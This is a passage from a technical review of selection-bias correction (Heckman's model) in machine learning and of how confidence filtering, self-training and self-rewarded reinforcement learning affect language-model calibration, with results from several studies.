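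The correction also depends on normally distributed errors. When Toomet and Henningsen simulated skewed errors, the joint fit often failed to converge, and when it did converge, its estimates could be badly biased. *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem* reports that non-normal errors can cause maximum likelihood estimates to falsely indicate severe selection bias.

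Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in *Criminology* that used Heckman's correction. Only four had a potentially valid exclusion restriction, and only three had clearly calculated the inverse Mills ratio. Many had used the predicted probability of selection instead. When the inverse Mills ratio is nearly a linear combination of the other predictors, an uncorrected regression can be more accurate, because its bias may be smaller than the random error the correction adds. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, similarly recommended ordinary regression on the selected cases when this problem is present.

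Researchers disagree about whether data can supply the exclusion restriction. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) uses an algorithm to choose which variables to leave out of the outcome equation, based on how well the equation fits and whether the estimated ρ falls within a range the user sets. On data about crime in US communities, this reduced the test error from 0.0218 to 0.0203. Bushway and colleagues argue that the case for an exclusion must rest on knowledge of the subject. Their position seems stronger, since a good fit among selected cases cannot show that a variable has no effect on unobserved outcomes.

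### A test with neural networks

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether the correction works when a neural network replaces the straight line. In the simulation, x ranged evenly from −3 to 3, and the outcome was sin(1.5x) + 0.5x plus a normal error with σ = 0.5. The chance of selection fell from about 95% to 5% as x rose, and also depended on a random instrument and on a hidden error that had correlation ρ with the outcome error. Each run had a pool of 2,000 cases, about half of which entered the training set. Howe repeated each setting eight times.

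Every method had to give intervals that contain the outcome 90% of the time. Howe measured how often they did so in the "selected-against" region, where the chance of selection was at most 30%. One method was a deep ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random settings and whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Another was importance weighting, by one over each case's chance of selection. Howe gave it the true chances, which an analyst would normally have to estimate. The results at ρ = 0.9 were:

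| Method | Instrument | Coverage of 90% intervals | Bias of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Importance weighting with true chances | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Two-step correction | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Joint likelihood | Yes | 89.1% | About 0 |
| Two-step correction | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Joint likelihood | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

The ensemble failed because all its networks learned the same biased average, so their agreement was no measure of the error. The methods did well when ρ was zero, so scarce data was not the cause. Weighting restored the right mix of x values, but at any given x the selected cases still had unusually high outcomes. Weighting even made the bias worse, because it gives the most weight to the cases with the lowest chance of selection, and those usually entered the sample only because their hidden error was large.

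Without the instrument, the two-step correction still beat the deep ensemble, whose coverage fell to 28.8%. Howe's abstract says the correction degrades "gracefully", but that is too favourable a description because its 90% intervals missed most outcomes. The joint likelihood's 84.7% coverage is also misleading, because its networks' predictions differed so much that the intervals became wide enough to include most outcomes despite being centred in the wrong place. The joint likelihood's average estimate of ρ was 0.14, when the true value was 0.9.

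An instrument matters more when the model is a flexible network. A linear function of x cannot reproduce the curve of λ, but a network can learn f(x) + ρσλ as a single function of x, which leaves nothing for the correction to explain. An instrument prevents this because it changes λ while x stays the same. Even with an instrument, Howe had to hold ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data in the joint fit to keep the network from absorbing the correction. The two-step version did not need this, and Howe recommends that version as the default.

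Howe also used two real datasets, on Californian house prices and wine quality, and removed half of the training outcomes by a rule that depended partly on a hidden error. The measure was calibration error in the selected-against region, where lower is better. At ρ = 0.8 the results were:

| Method | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step correction | 0.051 | 0.138 |
| Gaussian process (a smooth statistical curve with built-in uncertainty) | 0.114 | 0.164 |
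| Deep ensemble | 0.201 | 0.223 |
| Importance weighting with true chances | 0.235 | 0.252 |
| Ensemble trained on the complete data | 0.026 | 0.049 |

Coverage alone ranked the methods less clearly. The Gaussian process sometimes matched the correction's coverage, but did so with intervals that were too wide everywhere, covering 98% of outcomes in the well-sampled part of the housing data. These tests favour the correction somewhat, because Howe's selection rule included an instrument and had nearly the form the correction assumes.

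Howe then applied the model to public tables of AI benchmark scores, where researchers choose which results to report and no instrument is available. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, a common sign that the data cannot determine it.

### Versions for classifiers

The outcome in Heckman's model is a number, such as a wage, while a classifier predicts a category. Bushway and colleagues warn that adding λ to a model for yes-or-no outcomes is not a valid shortcut. The usual replacement is the bivariate probit, which has a probit equation for selection, another for the label, and a correlation between their errors.

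Chawla and Karakoulas tried the bivariate probit version of Heckman's model on records from a charity's mailing campaign, in which only people who replied had labels. The positive class made up 99.5% of the labelled training cases but only 5% of the test cases. The bivariate probit ranked the test cases better than any other method they tried.

Greene's likelihood extends the joint fit to other outcome models, including logistic regression. Mai and colleagues object that cases without labels contribute nothing to the gradient for the classifier's own coefficients. Those cases still help estimate the selection equation, as they do in Heckman's first step. In the experiments, however, Greene's method hardly improved on ignoring selection.

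Their alternative, BiasCorr, gives each unlabelled case a pseudo-label and a selection value between 0 and 1, so that it counts in training. On a census dataset, logistic regression reached 86.6% test accuracy with all the labels, 62.4% with only the selected ones and 62.9% with Greene's method. BiasCorr reached about 70% when logistic regression supplied the pseudo-labels and nearly 86% when a small neural network did. Changing the selection model made almost no difference, so most of the gain on this dataset seems to come from better pseudo-labels. The census experiment also used a simple rule that kept labels only for people with more than 12 years of education, which makes the missing labels MAR for any classifier that has education among its inputs.

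### Testing the premises on a self-filtering pipeline

None of these works applies Heckman's model to a model that filters its own training data. The argument below is reasoned from Heckman's assumptions and is not a published result.

When a filter selects by question with a fixed cut-off, the question alone determines the decision, so there is no hidden selection error u to correct for. If a probit model were fitted to the filter's decisions with confidence as its input, its coefficients would grow without limit, because confidence predicts every decision perfectly, and λ would shrink to zero for the kept questions.

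The dropped questions may not be safe to ignore even when Heckman's correction is zero. His model assumes a normally distributed selection error, which gives every case some chance of being selected. A hard confidence cut-off removes this overlap because questions below it are never selected.

A vote among sampled answers does make the selection of questions partly random. This randomness acts like u, but for a given question it is unrelated to the true answer, so ρ is zero and there is again no bias of the kind Heckman's correction removes.

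The errors can be correlated when a large model filters full-resolution photographs for a small model that trains on shrunken copies. The designers can still avoid Heckman's model by recording the large model's confidence and including it as a variable. Selection then depends only on observed data, although photographs below the cut-off still have no labels.

Filtering by answer creates correlated errors, because the random draw that produces an answer also helps determine whether the pipeline keeps it. Bushway and colleagues distinguish incidental selection, in which another process with a related error determines what the analyst observes, from explicit selection, in which the outcome's own value determines it. Heckman's correction is for incidental selection, so it does not fit the form of correlation created by filtering by answer, which is explicit selection.

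In the simplest explicit case, the data include only outcomes above a limit. This is equivalent to Heckman's model with ρ = 1. Toomet and Henningsen found that the joint fit failed on such data, while the two-step method estimated ρ at 1.15, which is impossible for a correlation.

A confidence filter fits Heckman's model less well, because it tends to keep answers near the centre. Suppose a model's numerical answers to a question follow a normal curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the pipeline keeps those between 40 and 60. About 68% of the answers remain, and their mean is still 50, but their standard deviation falls to 5.4. Heckman's two-step method corrects for a shift in the mean, so it would change nothing here, although the next model would learn to be almost twice as certain as it should be.

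With two possible labels, the direction of the dependence also changes from question to question. In the logistic example, the filter keeps label 1 at x = 3 but label 0 at x = −3. The bivariate probit has a single ρ for all questions, so it cannot represent this change in sign.

The lack of true outcomes is a more basic obstacle. Heckman observed actual wages for the women who worked. If the model produces every label in a pipeline, we observe no true outcome for any question, kept or dropped. The likelihood then contains only the selection terms, so every f(x) fits equally well.

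Using pseudo-labels as the outcomes makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. On the contested questions, a vote raised answer A from 60% of the model's samples to 93% of the training labels. A perfect correction would return A to 60%, the model's original probability for A, even if A were right on only 30% of those questions.

The first step of the method also requires records of what the filter dropped. Heckman calls a sample censored if the analyst can estimate each case's chance of selection from the data, and truncated if not. A team that logs every question has a censored sample, but someone who downloads only the filtered dataset has a truncated one and cannot fit the selection equation without outside information.

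Heckman's model best fits a pipeline in which people use their judgement to choose which questions to label. A reviewer might skip a question because it seems badly worded, or because the model's answer looks fine. If that impression is related to the true answer but isn't recorded, the errors in the selection and outcome equations are correlated. The reviewer's labels supply true outcomes for the selected questions, and the pipeline can log the questions the reviewer skips.

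### What could serve as an instrument

Howe suggests several instruments for machine learning, including the annotator or batch that an example came from and any randomness in how a system chooses its data. An annotator's identity works as an instrument only if the pipeline assigns questions to annotators at random and the annotator who selects a question doesn't also label it, since a strict selector might also be a strict grader. Random assignment to lenient and strict selectors would reproduce the loan example.

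A pipeline could also randomly draw a confidence threshold of 0.7 or 0.95 for each question before deciding whether to keep it. The draw affects selection but has no other connection to the true answer, so it meets the exclusion restriction. In the photograph example, the small model's designers could compare the labels of similar-looking images kept under each threshold. A difference would indicate that the large model's confidence reflects something about the label that is not visible in the shrunken images.

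When a model filters its own questions, there is no correlation to estimate, but a random threshold still restores overlap for questions with confidence between 0.7 and 0.95. Each now has a 50% chance of selection, so ordinary weighting can use these cases without assuming normal errors. Questions below 0.7 are still never selected, so weighting cannot account for them.

Other variables that affect selection would make poor instruments. Sampling temperature changes how often answers agree, but it also changes the answers. The number of samples in a vote affects both whether a question passes the filter and which answer wins, so it is valid only if the labels come from a source other than the vote. Question length affects confidence, but longer questions may also be harder.

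A random threshold helps only if someone supplies true labels for the questions that pass. A team with a budget for such labels could instead spend part of it labeling a random sample of the dropped questions, which would measure the missing outcomes directly.

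## What confidence filtering does to calibration

Confidence filtering can make a model overconfident, but so can other steps in the same pipelines. Separating their effects requires a baseline form of self-training that leaves confidence unchanged.

### A neutral form of self-training

Suppose a model samples an answer y from its own distribution p, and training then makes that answer more likely. Averaged over all possible answers, the update is zero:

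E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which training moves the parameters. The last steps hold because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameter values.

Take one of the contested questions from the voting example, with a probability of 0.6 for answer A and 0.4 for answer B. Training on A raises A's log-odds in proportion to 0.4, and training on B lowers them in proportion to 0.6. A comes up 60% of the time, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. In general, the push equals A's share of the training answers minus the model's current probability for A. The model becomes more confident in A whenever A's share is larger than that probability:

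| Training answers | A's share | Average push towards A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact samples | 60% | 0 |
| Samples at temperature 0.7 | 64% | +0.04 |
| Winning answers from votes with at least seven of eight in agreement | 93% | +0.33 |
| Hard labels, or only answers with probability above 0.5 | 100% | +0.40 |

Filtering by question leaves A's share at 60%, which is why it did no harm in the logistic example.

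Truncated sampling also raises the share of likely answers. Top-p sampling at 0.95, a common setting, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If one token has a probability of 96%, it is the only choice, so it makes up 100% of the training data at that position.

Training repeatedly on the same answers makes a model overconfident in a different way. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B a 40% probability on each of 100 questions. If it samples one answer per question, it will choose A on about 60 and B on about 40. If it then memorises those answers, its probability for A rises to nearly 100% on the first group and falls to nearly 0% on the second, even though the average is still about 60%.

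Sampling settings can have large effects even without a filter. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, using a changed temperature and excluding unlikely tokens, then trained the model on these solutions without checking whether they were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on competitive programming problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing only the original model's temperature moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%, so temperature alone could not reproduce the gain. The study measured accuracy, not calibration, but its result shows why tests of filtering should compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered samples drawn with the same settings.

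### Five rounds without a filter

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque studied how self-training affects the confidence of the language model Qwen3-1.7B. In each of five rounds, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions, with top-p at 0.95, and then trained on its answers for two passes. They tested the model from each round on 600 multiple-choice questions outside the training pool.

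The starting model was right on 57.3% of the test questions but had an average confidence of 96.3%, so anything that lowered its confidence would appear to improve its calibration. The researchers therefore first fitted a temperature on half of the test questions, which brought the calibration error (ECE) on the other half down to 0.074. They kept this temperature fixed and measured drift, the average confidence minus accuracy after the fifth round.

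Accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.573 to 0.567, and so did discrimination, from an AUROC of 0.711 to 0.704. Drift was +0.049, so the model had become about five percentage points more confident than its accuracy justified. The three runs gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 0.006.

The model also became less accurate on the fifth of the questions where it was most confident, falling from 0.867 (about 104 of 120 correct) to 0.800 (96 of 120). AUROC can miss this kind of decline because it gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell in all three runs.

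To find the cause, the researchers tracked the entropy of the answers the model generated for training. If the entropy stays the same from round to round, the model is not getting sharper.

| Training loop | Runs | Entropy kept per round | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p 0.95 | 3 | 79.5% | +0.049 |
| Exact sampling, two passes | 1 | 85.6% | +0.026 |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 3 | 88.1% | −0.003 |
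| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 3 | 94.4% | −0.017 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1 | 100.3% | −0.073 |

Repetition sharpened the model more than truncation did. Training on half the answers twice takes the same number of steps as training on all of them once, but it left the model with less of its entropy, so the amount of training cannot explain the whole effect. Truncation also reinforces itself, because a sharper model has more tokens above the 95% mark. The share of tokens with only one possible choice rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds.

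Entropy stayed flat with a single pass over exact samples, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. The same model still became underconfident on the multiple-choice test, with a drift of −0.073. The argument covers only the average effect on the answers the model samples in training, so it doesn't guarantee anything about confidence on a different kind of question.

### Keeping the more confident half

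The same researchers tested self-filtering by keeping the more confident half of each round's answers. Drift reached +0.046, compared with −0.003 when they kept a random half. The confidence-filtered model also sharpened faster, keeping 83.0% of its entropy per round, compared with 88.1% for the random half. Accuracy and AUROC were almost the same in both versions.

This is the most direct evidence that a confidence filter causes overconfidence, but the filtered loop was run only once, so the result cannot show how large the effect typically is. The gap of 0.049 is more than twice the standard deviation across three runs of the random-half version, which was 0.021.

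The unfiltered loop, trained on all 3,000 answers, drifted toward overconfidence as much as the filtered loop did, by +0.049. The drift disappeared when the model trained on a random half of the answers, but returned when the half was chosen by confidence. Comparing the filtered loop only with training on all the answers would have shown no difference.

Sumit and colleagues attribute the result to which answers the filter selects. Training on tokens that the model already predicts confidently makes it more confident, while training on tokens it is unsure of makes it less confident, and a confidence filter removes many of those uncertain tokens. The filter also judged only one sampled answer per question, so a low score could mean that the model was unsure about the question or that it had sampled an unlikely answer. The test therefore does not separate filtering by question from filtering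 by answer.

### Remedies, and recalibrating without labels

Some of the remedies in the same study kept confidence close to its calibrated starting level but did little to improve discrimination. The rest improved discrimination but made the model underconfident.

Truncated cross-entropy belongs to the first group. It ignores tokens the model predicts with probability above 0.9, so it is close to the reverse of a confidence filter. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely, had a similar effect. Focal loss weights each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for that token and γ sets how steeply the weight falls as p rises. Focal loss improved discrimination, as did training on two different samples per question.

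| Remedy | AUROC | Drift | ECE with the original temperature | ECE after label-free recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard loop) | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
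| Half the answers replaced by reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers is a standard defence against the decline that repeated self-training can cause. Here it pushed the model far into underconfidence. It also lowered the raw calibration error by 0.072, so without the calibrated starting point it would have looked like the best remedy in the table.

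The last column shows a correction that needs no new labels. After each round, the researchers chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. For every method except label smoothing, which softens the training targets, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature fitted on labels. The correction also reduced ECE from 0.247 to 0.057 in a model with 8 billion parameters that had trained only on reference answers.

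Combining focal loss with this recalibration gave an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop with the same recalibration. However, three runs per method were too few to show that focal loss works better than training less.

Entropy matching assumes that self-training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. In this experiment accuracy stayed near 57% throughout, so the starting model's level of uncertainty remained appropriate. If self-training had raised accuracy to 70%, restoring the original entropy would have left the model underconfident. The method also requires labels once, to calibrate the starting model.

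### Overconfidence from self-revision

A model can also become overconfident by repeatedly reviewing its own answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three forms of self-improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used Llama-2-7b-chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1.

In the first method, the model gave feedback on its answer and revised it over several rounds. In the second, the model wrote up to 128 or 512 tokens of reasoning before answering. The third began by fine-tuning the model on an outside dataset of corrected answers. None of the three used a confidence filter, and the first two did not change the model's parameters.

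Calibration error tended to rise over the rounds. It was highest for the reasoning model, while Llama-2's error stayed below 0.7 even with the first method, its worst. By the fifth round, both models were less accurate on their high-confidence answers. Fine-tuning, however, improved Llama-2's calibration, though it left the reasoning model with one of its highest errors.

Huang, Li and colleagues then tried calibrating the first method before the revisions, after them, or in every round, using a small network that predicts a suitable temperature for each task. According to the paper's abstract, calibrating in every round was most effective, but the results and conclusion favour a single calibration at the end. Calibrating at the start or in every round left the error relatively high, and for Llama-2 it was well above the error with no calibration.

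Calibrating at the start plausibly failed because later revisions change the model's confidence. The poor result for calibrating in every round is harder to explain, since each of those rounds also ends with a calibration. The researchers suggest that the revisions dilute the calibration's effect. In the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, an outdated temperature gave an ECE of 0.090 in the standard loop, almost the same as the 0.089 from one refitted on labels. With focal loss, which changed confidence much more, the outdated temperature gave 0.147 and the refitted one 0.091.

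### Earlier findings in image classification

Image classification researchers had already linked pseudo-labels to poor calibration. They call it confirmation bias when a model learns its own wrong pseudo-labels and becomes more confident in them. Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, varied the confidence threshold in FixMatch and found that settings with lower calibration error also tended to have higher accuracy.

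*Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) compared FixMatch and two successors, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, with a network trained only on the few labelled images. The successors adjust the threshold for each class. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, all three methods were more accurate than the network trained only on labelled images, but worse calibrated.

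They trace the overconfidence to hard labels. For more than 80% of the images in use, the network predicted the same class for the lightly altered image and its heavily distorted copy. The loss on such an image is −log(max p), which training can lower only by raising the probability of the class the network already predicts.

This loss is especially steep when the network is unsure. With two classes and a top probability of 0.55, its slope is 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82. Entropy, which earlier methods minimised directly, has a slope of only 0.20 there. Hard labels therefore push this uncertain prediction towards certainty about nine times as strongly as entropy does, even if the preferred class is wrong.

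To reduce the effect, Mishra and colleagues added a penalty for large gaps between the network's top class score and its other scores. With 200 labelled images from CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered FixMatch's ECE from 27.8 to 21.6 percentage points and its error rate from 31.3% to 27.6%. Better accuracy accounts for much of the calibration gain. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equalled its accuracy plus its ECE, which was 96.5% without the penalty and 94.0% with it. Higher accuracy then accounts for about 3.7 points of the 6.2-point improvement in ECE, and lower confidence for the other 2.5.

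The same arithmetic may explain the link that Loh and colleagues found. When a network's confidence is close to 100% on every prediction, its calibration error nearly equals its error rate, so the two rise and fall together. These comparisons also do not separate the effect of the threshold from that of the hard labels.

### Overconfidence from correct answers

Training only on correct answers can also make a model overconfident, even though the filter removes confident mistakes. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested STaR, which keeps a model's worked solutions if they reach the reference answer. After three rounds on competition mathematics problems, they measured each model's confidence with a yes-or-no version of P(True).

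They also tested their own method, EpiCaR. The model still learns to write only the correct solutions, but it also learns to answer "yes" when shown a correct solution and "no" when shown one that STaR would discard.

| Model | ECE before training | ECE after STaR | ECE after EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3, 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
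| Qwen-3, 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3, 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3, 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Training only on successes made calibration much worse in only one of the six models Yeom and colleagues tested, Qwen-3 4B, and that model's discrimination improved at the same time. They nonetheless describe worse calibration as a general drawback of this training. Using the rejected answers gave better calibration than STaR in the four larger models, but worse calibration in the two smallest.

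Discarding wrong answers does more obvious damage when a model is being trained to state its confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli sampled ten answers from a 4-billion-parameter model to each of 2,000 trivia questions. Each question's training target was a confidence between 5% and 95%, based on how many of the ten answers were right. Cacioli originally planned to keep only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, and nearly all of these had high targets. Training on them lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509, so the model's stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

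When Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, AUROC rose to 0.774. The model learned to state a confidence of either 5% or 95%, but those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively, so it remained poorly calibrated. Cacioli added the unfiltered version only after the planned one had failed, and ran each version once. The filter used reference answers, but a strict confidence filter would also leave few low-confidence targets to learn from.

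Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers has a similar effect on confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

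The same change in confidence can explain both of these seemingly contradictory results. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to about 93% before training and 100% afterwards, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. Calibration improved on HotpotQA only because many more answers were right. The AUROC of 0.50 in both cases fits this explanation, because a model with constant confidence would get the same score.

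Damani and colleagues also tested a reward that takes stated confidence into account. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, stating a confidence of q = p maximizes the average reward, which is then p². The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. ECE fell to 0.03 on HotpotQA and to 0.21 on the other datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy.

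Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked confidence during training with a correctness reward. The average confidence of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of the calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The overconfidence measure avoids some of the ambiguity in ECE, although it also depends on accuracy.

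Under a correctness reward, the best policy gives no probability to wrong answers. One paper offers a proof that this policy also puts all its probability on a single correct response, but that conclusion is too strong, because if a question has two correct responses, splitting the probability between them earns the same reward. Ruling out wrong answers with certainty would be justified on training questions, but it becomes overconfidence if the certainty carries over to new questions that the model gets wrong.

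A penalty for moving too far from the original model can limit the harm to calibration. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that such a penalty restored the calibration of a 3-billion-parameter model under three reinforcement learning methods but somewhat reduced its accuracy.

### Overconfidence before any filtering

Many models are overconfident before they begin to select their own data. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Presenting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points to calibration error.

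A further experiment tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. The experiment placed the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then measured the model's confidence in it. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's reply, by 0.158 with P(True), 0.181 with a stated percentage and 0.268 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The experiment used all four options for each question, so many of the answers were ones the model would not have chosen.

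This bias matters most when a pipeline applies a fixed cut-off to the model's ratings of its own answers, because inflated ratings let more answers through. Presenting each answer to the model as if the user had written it improved calibration without retraining, so a pipeline could collect its ratings the same way.

### Results that point the other way

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on long, model-written reasoning traces made models more accurate and better calibrated on tasks that require reasoning. But the training often made their confidence less useful for detecting wrong answers.

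A more direct challenge comes from *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), in which van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues used a model's own confidence as its reward. They generated ten answers to each question and scored each answer by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged across token positions. They then trained a reward model to prefer the higher-scoring answers and used it for reinforcement learning.

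| Model and test | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% → 61.1% | 25.1 → 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% → 97.0% | 16.1 → 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% → 88.1% | 12.2 → 12.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% → 98.8% | 7.4 → 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% → 58.6% | 42.9 → 41.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4% → 78.1% | 20.8 → 18.4 |

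The two largest improvements could have happened without the model becoming more cautious. If Phi-2 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 80% before training and 81% after, and its calibration improved because it answered more questions correctly.

Gemma 2, by contrast, was mostly underconfident on ARC Easy, a set of elementary science questions. It answered 97% of them correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 of its 16 percentage points of calibration error, and at least 13 came from underconfidence. Rewarding confident answers should help such a model. The training did not raise confidence everywhere, though. Van Niekerk and colleagues show one question on which confidence in a wrong answer fell from 0.993 to 0.712.

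The improvement also depended on the training method. Training Gemma 2 directly on the ranked answers, without a separate reward model, raised its expected calibration error (ECE) on ARC Easy from 16.1 to 18.8 points.

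## What repeated rounds of filtering do

When a pipeline repeats labelling, filtering and training, the model trained in one round is used to filter the data for the next, so the questions kept and the errors in their labels change from round to round.

In the logistic example, where the true slope is 1, training on hard labels makes the next model's slope steeper. If the cut-off stays at 0.9, the filter admits more questions each time, and their labels are less accurate:

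| Slope of the current model | Questions kept | Confidence at the cut-off | Actual accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x beyond ±2.2 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | x beyond ±1.1 | 90% | 75% |
| 4 | x beyond ±0.55 | 90% | 63% |

The contested questions return, but the labels on some of them are now wrong more than a third of the time. A filter that keeps the most confident half of the pool would keep the same questions in every row, because a steeper slope does not change how the questions rank by confidence. Confidence can also drift up without any filter, as it did in the standard five-round loop of *Temperature, Not Knowledge*.

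Much of the evidence on repeated rounds comes from test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which repeats the cycle much faster, with a new vote at every training step.

### Why repeated votes sharpen a model

He and colleagues analysed majority voting under a standard training objective, which combines the average reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. With TTRL's reward of 1 or 0, the best model under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each majority response by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the reference model gives the majority answer a probability of p, the new probability p′ satisfies

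p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

The analysis uses the current model as the reference in each round, so the odds grow by the same factor every time. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% probability rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. A penalty tied permanently to the original model would in principle stop the rise at 80%. He and colleagues varied the penalty along with other settings in their experiments, but nearly all the runs still deteriorated eventually.

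Their theorem states that the majority answer's probability converges to 1. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability. The second assumption is too weak to guarantee this, since a probability that rises from 60% towards a limit of 70% would satisfy it. The probability does converge to 1 if each round completes the full update in the formula, but real training takes only a step in that direction.

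The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct. Sharpening removes scattered mistakes when the majority is right, but removes correct minority answers when it is wrong. The method therefore helps only where the model's initial confidence aligns with correctness. It would also amplify refusals if they were the most frequent response.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run rewarded answers that matched the majority vote, and another rewarded answers that matched the reference answer. At first, the model trained on majority votes matched or beat the other on three sets of competition problems. Later, its majority-vote reward kept rising while its test scores and the share of correct rewards fell.

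Sharpening can explain why the rewards became less accurate. The rewards that Zuo and colleagues measured were mostly accurate at the start because the model's wrong answers were scattered. As the model concentrates on one answer, its wrong answers become less scattered, and when all the sampled answers are the same wrong one, every reward is wrong.

He and colleagues compared five confidence-based rewards, and the model deteriorated in different ways:

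- Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards next-token probabilities that are far from uniform, declined most slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token lowers the product.
- Two rewards based on average entropy or log-probability led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

Some of the decline under the last three rewards therefore came from the form of the responses, and that part is weak evidence about the loss of hard questions. Tuning delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

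The researchers also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. For 22 of them, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence rose. The top answer changed between right and wrong for only three problems.

### Small datasets and the collapse step

Whether training collapsed depended on the size of the training set. He et al. trained with majority voting for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable on sets of 128 or fewer and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Across three random seeds for each size, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

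One proposed explanation for the stability of training on few problems is that the model adapts to them locally, without changing its general behaviour. After training on 32 problems, its output distribution had moved from the original by 0.057 on a standard measure of divergence, about half as much as after training on 512. That difference supports the explanation but seems too small to prove it. Training on the 40 problems of a competition test was also stable, and improved scores on that test and a second one. The stability of training on small sets may explain why TTRL, which often trains on small test sets, looks safer than using the same reward on a large training set.

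He and colleagues also used the collapse to assess the starting model. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from training with reference answers. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach it. The test used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for full training with reference answers.

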